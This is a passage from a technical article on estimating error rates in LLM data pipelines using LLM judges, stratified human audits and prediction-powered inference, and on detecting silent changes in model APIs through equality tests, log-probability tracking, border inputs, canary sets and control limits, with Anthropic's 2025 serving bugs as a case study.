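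Both studies used the Rogan–Gladen correction, so they show only that this correction is a poor way to use a judge. *The RAT* (2026) used a different statistical model and also found that large numbers of verdicts from a judge with many false positives could not replace even a modest number of human labels.

The best real test of PPI++ comes from Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, who built a free software library called GLIDE. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge whether an AI agent had behaved unsafely in each of 568 conversations. Experts had marked 52.5% as unsafe, while the judge flagged 65.5%, a bias of 13 points. Martinon and colleagues then repeatedly hid all but 100 of the expert labels and compared the methods:

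| Method | Width of 90% interval | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 human labels alone | 16.4 points | 100 |
| PPI++ | 13.7 points | 143 |
| PPI++, more labels where the judge was unsure | 13.5 points | 148 |
| PPI++, stratified by type of task | 13.1 points | 157 |
| Judge alone | 6.6 points | None, because the interval missed the true value far too often |

PPI++ removed the 13-point bias and made the intervals 16% to 20% narrower. The narrowing is modest, but the judge's verdicts cost very little. Martinon and colleagues recommend at least 50 human labels per stratum, but their own stratified test averaged only 20. The test still worked, probably because about half of the conversations were unsafe. In a pipeline with a 4% error rate, 50 labeled outputs would include about two errors, and the usual intervals would be unreliable. GLIDE includes resampling methods for small samples,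 but no method can estimate an error rate precisely from two errors.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses constrained maximum likelihood to improve the estimate from a small sample. The method finds the error rate and the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate that together best explain all the human and judge labels, but it limits the judge's error rates to a range that the human labels make plausible. This limit adds a small bias but reduces random variation. The mean squared error, which counts both, was up to 9% lower than with PPI++ and similar methods, and up to about 30% lower with strata.

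A 9% reduction has about the same effect as adding 10% more labels. The advantage shrinks as the number of labels grows, because more labels don't remove the bias from a wrong range. Shen and colleagues also show that when errors are rare, a mistake in the false-positive rate causes by far the most bias. At an error rate of 3.9%, it causes about 25 times as much bias as an equally large mistake in the sensitivity.

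### Labels from an older run

Human labels are expensive, so a team may want to reuse last month's. This can work even if the error rate has changed, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity have not, but it depends on the estimator. Suppose the error rate has risen from 3.9% to 8%, and the same judge now flags 9.2% of items. PPI would still subtract last month's correction of 2.1 points and report 7.1%. Rogan–Gladen would correctly report 8%, because it takes only the judge's sensitivity and specificity from the old labels. Lee and colleagues consider this its main advantage.

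However, a change in the pipeline or its inputs often changes how well the judge works too. Ameur and colleagues derive the resulting bias. If the old rates were *Se*₀ and *Sp*₀ and the new ones are *Se*₁ and *Sp*₁, then Rogan–Gladen is off by:

[*θ*(*Se*₁ − *Se*₀) + (1 − *θ*)(*Sp*₀ − *Sp*₁)]/(*Se*₀ + *Sp*₀ − 1)

If the specificity has dropped from 97% to 95% and the true error rate is still 3.9%, the estimate will be 6.4%. Changes of this size are realistic. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest task records but only 18% to 48% among the longest. A judge's accuracy could drop in a similar way if a supplier starts sending longer listings.

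A new extraction model can also invalidate the old labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, May 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. When the same judge error rates were used for both models, Rogan–Gladen estimates put Gemma 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with another, and neither interval included zero. The judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at about 14 points.

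Fiedler recommends reporting *Se* + *Sp* − 1 for each model, with an interval, and treating corrected estimates with suspicion if the value is low or differs between models. This check can miss problems. On maths questions, the difference in this value between the models was not statistically significant, but the shared correction still produced a clear gap between two models that were practically tied.

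If only the judge has changed, the team can run the new judge on the items that people have already labelled and recalculate the correction. Converting the old judge's scores into the new one's is less reliable. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), such a conversion helped modestly with Qwen judges and made things worse with Gemma judges.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. If reviewers make mistakes, PPI++ will precisely estimate the error rate those reviewers would have reported for the whole run, not the true rate. Suppose 3.9% of listings are wrong, and reviewers miss 30% of those and wrongly reject 0.5% of the rest. They will report an error rate of 3.2%, and adding labels or improving the judge won't correct this. The reviewers of Amazon's adverts seem to have missed about 60% of the bad texts.

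Reviewer mistakes also make the judge look worse than it is, as they probably did for Amazon's automatic advert grader. With the reviewer error rates above, the judge's specificity would appear to be 96.1% instead of 97%, and its sensitivity 68% instead of 80%. The items on which the judge and the reviewer disagree are therefore worth rechecking, but correcting only those would bias the estimate, because reviewers also make mistakes on items where the judge agrees with them.

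### A judge that shares the pipeline's mistakes

Models often make the same errors, so a judge model may approve the values that the pipeline gets wrong. This lowers the judge's sensitivity and widens the confidence interval, but it doesn't bias the estimate from prediction-powered inference, as long as people label a random sample of the pipeline's real outputs.

The estimate can be too low if the sensitivity is measured in some other way, such as by planting errors in correct records. Suppose 10,000 of the 39,000 wrong listings are due to the pipeline treating a cup as 8 ounces, and the judge does the same, so it never flags them. It catches 80% of the other errors and 80% of the planted ones. The judge would flag 5.2% of the run, and Rogan–Gladen with a sensitivity of 80% would give an error rate of 2.9%, which leaves out almost all of the cup errors.

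### An audit plan for one million listings

Suppose a company has processed a million listings and can label at most 1,000 of them by hand. At two minutes each, that is about 33 hours of work.

The team first writes down what counts as an error, such as a record in which at least one field used by a search filter is wrong or not supported by the listing. Two people then try the rules on a few listings from an earlier run and fix the rules wherever they disagree.

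Next, an LLM judge grades every listing. At 1,000 tokens per listing and $1 per million tokens, this costs about $1,000. Judging a random 100,000 listings and sampling from those would cost a tenth as much and be nearly as precise.

The company then stratifies the listings by the judge's verdict, with a separate stratum for its 20,000 best sellers. It sets aside 100 labels for checking the reviewers, gives 150 to the best sellers, and divides the other 750 among the remaining listings by Neyman allocation. The flagged listings get 27% of these 750 labels, although they make up only 6% of the listings, because a flagged listing may be right or wrong, while a passed one is almost certainly right.

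The company doesn't know the error rates, so it uses the first 200 labels as a pilot and divides the rest according to the results. Ameur and colleagues show that this kind of two-stage audit stays unbiased if the team chooses the pilot listings at random and draws the later ones from the remaining listings with known probabilities. The team also has to fix the weight of each stage in the final estimate in advance.

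The results might look like this (the numbers are made up, and the two stages are combined for simplicity):

| Stratum | Listings | Labels | Found wrong | Estimated wrong listings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best sellers | 20,000 | 150 | 3 | 400 |
| Others, flagged by the judge | 58,800 | 200 | 104 | 30,600 |
| Others, passed by the judge | 921,200 | 550 | 4 | 6,700 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 900 | 111 | 37,700 |

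The estimated error rate is 3.8%. Without the weights it would be 111/900, or 12.3%. The standard error is 0.39 percentage points, and a simple random sample would need about 2,300 labels for the same precision. The estimate doesn't depend on the judge's sensitivity or specificity, because people checked random samples of both the flagged and the passed listings.

The usual 95% interval is 3.0% to 4.5%, but its upper end is too low because it relies on only four errors among the passed listings. An exact interval for the passed listings is 0.2% to 1.9%. Using it gives an overall range of about 3.1% to 4.9%, or 31,000 to 49,000 wrong listings.

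The last 100 labels are for checking the reviewers. Fifty listings with known errors are mixed into the reviewers' work, and a second person rechecks 50 listings that the reviewers rejected. If the reviewers catch 45 of the 50 known errors, and 5% of their rejections are mistakes, the corrected error rate is 3.8% × 0.95/0.90, or about 4.0%. The known errors should be real ones from earlier runs where possible, since planted errors may be easier to spot. This check is more informative than having a second person recheck 100 accepted listings. Even if all 100 were right, by the rule of three up to 3% of accepted listings could still be wrong, or about 29,000.

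At the earlier example's cost per error, the best sellers' 400 errors cost $8,000 and the other 37,300 cost about $7,500. But three errors in 150 labels are consistent with an error rate from 0.4% to 5.7%, so the best sellers' errors could cost from $1,700 to $23,000. A company that cares more about the cost than the error rate should move several hundred labels from the ordinary listings to the best sellers.

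## Detecting change from one run to the next

Labelling 1,000 listings takes about 33 hours, so few companies will audit every nightly run. Between audits, they need quicker ways to detect drift, the engineering term for change over time. Drift can come from the inputs, the pipeline or the model service.

Inputs can change while the code and the model stay the same. For example, a supplier may start sending longer listings, or move the tank capacity from the text into a photo, and either change makes the job harder.

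Pipelines change when somebody rewords a prompt, replaces a PDF converter or upgrades a library. LiteLLM, whose software passes requests to model providers, describes an upgrade in July 2026 that broke prompt caching for some customers and raised their daily spending two- to threefold. The answers were still correct and every request still returned a success code, so the only symptoms were higher bills and more cache misses.

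Changes in the model service are the hardest to see, because the provider can alter the software or hardware without telling anyone.

### What a pinned model name promises

Many providers offer both general model names, such as "gpt-4o", and dated ones, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06". The provider can point the general name at a newer model at any time. Pinning means using the dated name, which is supposed to refer to one fixed version of the trained model. Pinning does not prevent changes to the serving software, the hardware, the safety filters or any hidden instructions that the provider adds.

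Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, tested how much a model varies while its name stays the same. OpenAI's older interface returns a "system fingerprint" with each answer, a code for the configuration that produced it. Between March 11 and May 10, 2026, they sent one fixed prompt to six model names, with the same account and settings each time, and collected 11,600 fingerprints per name.

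| Model name | Distinct fingerprints | Share of the most common one |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 77 | 14.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4.1 | 223 | 7.2% |

Even the most stable dated model name had 37 configurations in two months. But a new fingerprint doesn't mean the answers changed. OpenAI does not document exactly what the fingerprint covers, and now lists it as deprecated. An alert for every new fingerprint would also fire too often to be useful, since two random requests to gpt-4o-2024-08-06 would have had different fingerprints about 90% of the time.

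Providers have underestimated what can change around a fixed model. In April 2024, Jason Clinton of Anthropic responded to complaints about Claude 3 by saying that every server loaded the same frozen model file and ran the same software. He saw nowhere that "drift could happen" (reproduced in Willison, 2024). Sixteen months later, the software that runs the models did cause drift.

### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

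Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. In August and September 2025, three bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. The table follows the company's own account, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025).

| Bug | Models | Dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Sonnet 4 | From August 5, with a fix on September 4 | Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs |
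| Corrupted output | Opus 4 and 4.1, Sonnet 4 | August 25 to 28 (Opus), August 25 to September 2 (Sonnet) | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code |
| Faulty token selection | Haiku 3.5, probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From late August to September 4 (Haiku) or September 12 (Opus 3) | The most probable token sometimes dropped out |

The misrouting initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers made it much more common, and it peaked at 16% of requests in one hour on August 31. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have follow-up messages sent there too. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. For customers who bought the same model through Amazon, the share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18%,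 and through Google it was below 0.0004%.

The third bug came from the same kind of rounding that causes ordinary run-to-run noise. The models calculated token probabilities with 16 bits per number, but the compiler, which translates Anthropic's code for Google's chips, moved some steps to 32 bits. The most probable token could then differ between steps, and the software sometimes discarded it.

In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a related problem at temperature zero. On August 26, engineers removed it because they thought they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a second flaw, in an approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, which gave completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic eventually replaced the approximate method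 with an exact calculation, which was slightly slower.

Anthropic opened a public incident only in early September, about a month after the misrouting began. Its tests had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. The three bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. When complaints surged on August 29, nobody connected them with that day's routing change. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic says detailed user reports helped it find the bugs.

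Those users were mostly reading the answers. In a pipeline that processes 1,000 items a night, a 0.8% misrouting rate would affect about eight items. Even if all eight came back wrong, the increase in errors would be hard to distinguish from chance in an audit of 1,000 items.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three product changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026. One of them, an instruction to write shorter answers, had passed weeks of internal tests. The changes did not affect the API, the interface that pipelines use.

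### Comparing whole answers

A customer can test a model service for changes from the outside by comparing its current answers with earlier ones, but real changes can be hard to distinguish from ordinary run-to-run noise.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use 25 prompts and collect about ten answers to each, up to 50 tokens long. They do this once for a reference, such as last month's service or the model's published files, and once for the service today. For every two answers to the same prompt, the test measures similarity as the share of positions with the same token. It then calculates:

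distance = (average similarity among old answers) + (average similarity among new answers) − 2 × (average similarity between old and new answers)

If nothing has changed, an old answer resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, and the distance is close to zero. If the three averages are 0.30, 0.32 and 0.25, the distance is 0.12. A permutation test checks whether chance could explain that distance. It shuffles all the answers into two random groups, recalculates the distance, and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance at least as large, the test reports a change.

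In simulations, the test detected models that stored their numbers less precisely or added a hidden watermark to their text at a median rate of 77.4%. It was much less likely to detect a model that differed only in using 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints, each one of Meta's Llama models served by one provider. Eleven differed from the versions Meta had released, some by more than an entirely different model would have.

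Each audit cost less than $1, which is cheap for a monthly check, but sampling every hour would cost about $146 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. A company can use its own prompts for the audit.

### Tracking the probabilities of one token

Some services return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the answer. These probabilities contain much more information than the text because they can change long before the chosen token does. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses them, with a one-letter prompt, "x", and a single token of output.

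The test repeats this request about ten times in each period and averages each token's log probability across the repeats. Suppose three tokens averaged −0.4, −1.5 and −3.2 last week and average −0.7, −1.1 and −3.4 now. The absolute differences are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, and their mean, 0.3, is the test statistic. A permutation test then shows whether a difference of that size is likely by chance.

Hourly sampling with this method costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices. On 290 slightly altered versions of five small models, the method had an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.67 for Model Equality Testing. It could detect a single extra step of training.

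Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for over four months. They flagged a change only if the statistic rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and passed a fixed minimum. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None of the four providers they asked confirmed a change, though one, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

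Monitoring in 2025 detected no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. This was before the fingerprint study, so the two results can't be compared directly, but together they suggest that a service can rotate through many configurations without much effect on its output.

The main obstacle is that only 23% of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned probabilities. The method can also miss a change that affects only later tokens, such as a tendency to end answers sooner.

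### Watching prompts that are nearly tied

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) get similar sensitivity from the text alone. They look for "border inputs", prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally probable. At temperature zero, a tiny change in the model doesn't affect the output for most prompts, but at a near-tie it can make the model choose the same one of the two tokens every time.

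The program finds border inputs by sending many one-token prompts three times each and keeping those that give more than one answer. It samples each of these 50 times as a reference. At every later check, it sends five border inputs three times each and compares the token frequencies with the reference. If a prompt that used to alternate between two tokens now gives only one, the model has probably changed.

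Three samples are so few that, if two tokens are equally likely, all three will match each other 25% of the time even though nothing has changed. The method therefore averages over five prompts, and the researchers counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.

Hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices and detect changes with an AUROC of 0.90. About three-quarters of 131 commercial endpoints had at least one usable border input. A fully deterministic server would have no border inputs at temperature zero, but a single different answer to the same input would then reveal a change.

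In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, eight changed. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, almost three times the rate in the earlier study, although the newer trial favoured cheap endpoints. One of the eight changes had an unusually clear cause. On January 29, Together AI had redirected the name Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model of twice the size. The company had announced this in its public changelog, so reading changelogs can reveal some changes.

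### Statistics of the output text

A pipeline that writes text already produces enough of it to test for change. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compared simple features of two large sets of texts, such as word count and how positive the wording was, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 40% of last month's texts had 50 words or fewer and 55% of this month's do, the gap at 50 words is 15 percentage points.

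With 11,000 texts in each set, word count detected a 3% change in the mix of two models in 97% of comparisons, but never a 2% change. With 22,000, it detected a 2% change in 84% of comparisons, but never a 1% change. Small changes are missed because the gap between two sets of *n* texts has to exceed about 1.36 × √(2/*n*) to be significant at the 5% level, which is 1.8 points for 11,000 texts and 1.3 points for 22,000. Replacing 1% of the texts can widen the gap by at most 1 point.

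These experiments used OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which may differ more in style than two versions of a current model. The researchers also used the same prompts for both sets. In a real pipeline, word counts change when the products change, so this test can't distinguish the effects of new inputs from those of a new model unless the inputs are fixed.

### What the tests would have made of the Anthropic faults

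| Test | What it needs | Cost | Smallest change it detects well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | About 250 answers per period | Under $1 per audit | Less precise numbers, a watermark, a different model |
| Log-probability tracking | Token probabilities from the provider | $0.14 a year, hourly | One step of extra training |
| Border inputs | Answers at or near temperature zero | $2.20 a year, hourly | One step of extra training, slightly less reliably |
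| Text statistics | At least 11,000 texts per period | Almost nothing if the texts already exist | 3% of texts from another model |

The first three tests are designed to detect a change that affects every request, but a fault like Anthropic's misrouting affects only some. With one probe an hour and 0.8% of requests misrouted, there is only an 18% chance that any of a day's 24 probes would reach a wrong server, and one odd reading barely changes an average. At that rate, the text test would need at least 58,000 texts per period, even if the misrouted answers looked nothing like the others. All four tests would have had a much better chance when 16% of requests were misrouted, but only if they sampled during the hours when the problem was at its worst.

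### Signals from the pipeline itself

None of these tests can detect a new kind of listing or a bad edit to a prompt. To detect these, a company needs to monitor its own outputs, and the most useful signals are simple counts.

| Signal | Example of what it catches | Example of what it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Items sent and received | A program that ignores the file of failed requests | Answers saved under the wrong product |
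| Null rate for each field | A new page layout that hides the tank capacity | Invented values where there used to be nulls |
| Share of each label | A model that suddenly flags far fewer comments | Equal numbers of errors in both directions |
| Most common values | The same $34 million for 1,100 contracts | Wrong values that are all different |
| Output length | Answers that break off halfway | "76 oz" instead of "67 oz" |
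| Cost per item | A broken prompt cache | Any error that costs nothing extra |

It helps to calculate these separately for each supplier and category. If one supplier provides 2% of the listings and all its tank capacities disappear, the overall null rate rises by only about 2 percentage points.

### Setting a control limit

These numbers vary from day to day even if nothing is wrong, so the company has to decide how large a change should trigger an alert. A common choice is the three-sigma limit, which is three standard deviations from the usual level. If a field is normally null in 4% of items and the pipeline processes 1,000 items a day, the standard deviation is √(0.04 × 0.96/1,000), or 0.62 percentage points, and the limits are about 2.1% and 5.9%. The lower limit matters too, because a sudden drop in nulls may mean that the model has started inventing values.

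If the null rate jumps to 7%, the chance of an alert on the first day is about 92%. If it rises only to 5%, the chance is 11% a day, so the first alert would take about nine days on average.

The formula assumes that items are independent, but listings from the same supplier are not. If they come in groups of 20 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the design effect is 2.9 and the upper limit should be about 7.2%. A limit of 5.9% would cause a false alarm about every two weeks. The simplest solution is to calculate the standard deviation from the daily rates of the past few months, which already reflect this clustering.

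For very large pipelines, the upper limit is too tight. With a million items a day, the formula sets it at 4.06%, and almost any harmless change in the product mix would push the rate above it. The alert should then also require a minimum change large enough to matter, such as half a percentage point.

### False alarms when there are many fields

A three-sigma limit on one field gives a false alarm on about 0.27% of days, or roughly once a year. But if a company monitors 200 fields that vary independently, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is 1 − 0.9973²⁰⁰, or 42%. People soon learn to ignore alerts that go off several times a week for no reason.

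One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. To keep the overall rate at 1% a day across 200 fields, each field's false-alarm rate can be only 0.005%. That requires limits of about four standard deviations, which raises the upper limit for the null rate from 5.9% to 6.5%. The chance of catching a jump to 7% on the first day then falls from 92% to about 71%.

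Another remedy is to keep the three-sigma limits but send an alert only if the same field is outside them two days in a row. If false alarms are independent from day to day, 200 fields would produce less than one false alert a year. A jump to 7% would still trigger an alert on the second day about 85% of the time. This seems the better choice for most pipelines, unless a single bad day would do serious harm.

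### Canary sets

A canary set is a fixed set of items that the pipeline reprocesses on a schedule, so any change in the results must come from the pipeline or the model service. The company first runs the set several times to learn its usual flip rate. If that rate is 3% on a set of 300 items, about nine decisions will differ from the reference in a typical run, and the three-sigma limit is about 18.

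The canary items should run on the same provider, with the same settings and in the same time slot as the real items, because the Anthropic faults varied by platform and by hour. If the pipeline uses multi-item prompts, the canary items also have to stay in the same groups, because regrouping alone can change over 10% of decisions. Borderline items make the canary set more sensitive for the same reason that border inputs do, but they also raise the usual flip rate.

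The set can also show where a change came from, if the company keeps a copy of the old prompt, settings and library versions:

| Canary set, old pipeline | Canary set, new pipeline | Daily outputs | Most likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Different | New kinds of input |
| Same | Different | Different | An edit to the pipeline |
| Different | Different | Different | The model service |

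Two changes at once can blur this picture, so it's best not to edit the prompt on the day of a model upgrade.

A canary set of 300 items would not have caught the Anthropic misrouting when it affected 0.8% of requests, because only two or three items would have been misrouted. At 16%, 48 items would have been misrouted. If a third of those answers had changed, the total would have been about 25 flips, well above the limit of 18.

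### Why monitoring doesn't replace audits

An output distribution can stay the same while accuracy gets much worse. Suppose 300 coffee makers are semi-automatic and 300 are fully automatic, and the pipeline labels all of them correctly. After a change, it mislabels 60 of each. The counts are still 300 and 300, so an alert based on them doesn't fire, but a fifth of the labels are wrong.

Every test in this section could also detect a change when the answers are better, for example because a provider fixed a bug or improved a model. People have to read some of the outputs to tell whether the answers got better or worse. For a canary set with yes-or-no decisions, they need to check only the items whose answers changed.

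However, the canary set gets less representative with age. It contains last year's listings, so it can't show how the pipeline handles a product type that didn't exist then. The company therefore also needs audit samples from current runs, even when there have been no alerts.

A small regular sample is enough to catch large problems if the company pools the results over several weeks. With 100 listings a week and a usual error rate of 4%, the three-sigma limit is about ten errors. If the error rate doubled to 8%, the weekly count would reach that limit only about a quarter of the time. Over four weeks, with 400 listings, the limit is 28 errors, and the count would reach it about 80% of the time after the same increase. Labeling 400 listings takes about 13 hours a month.
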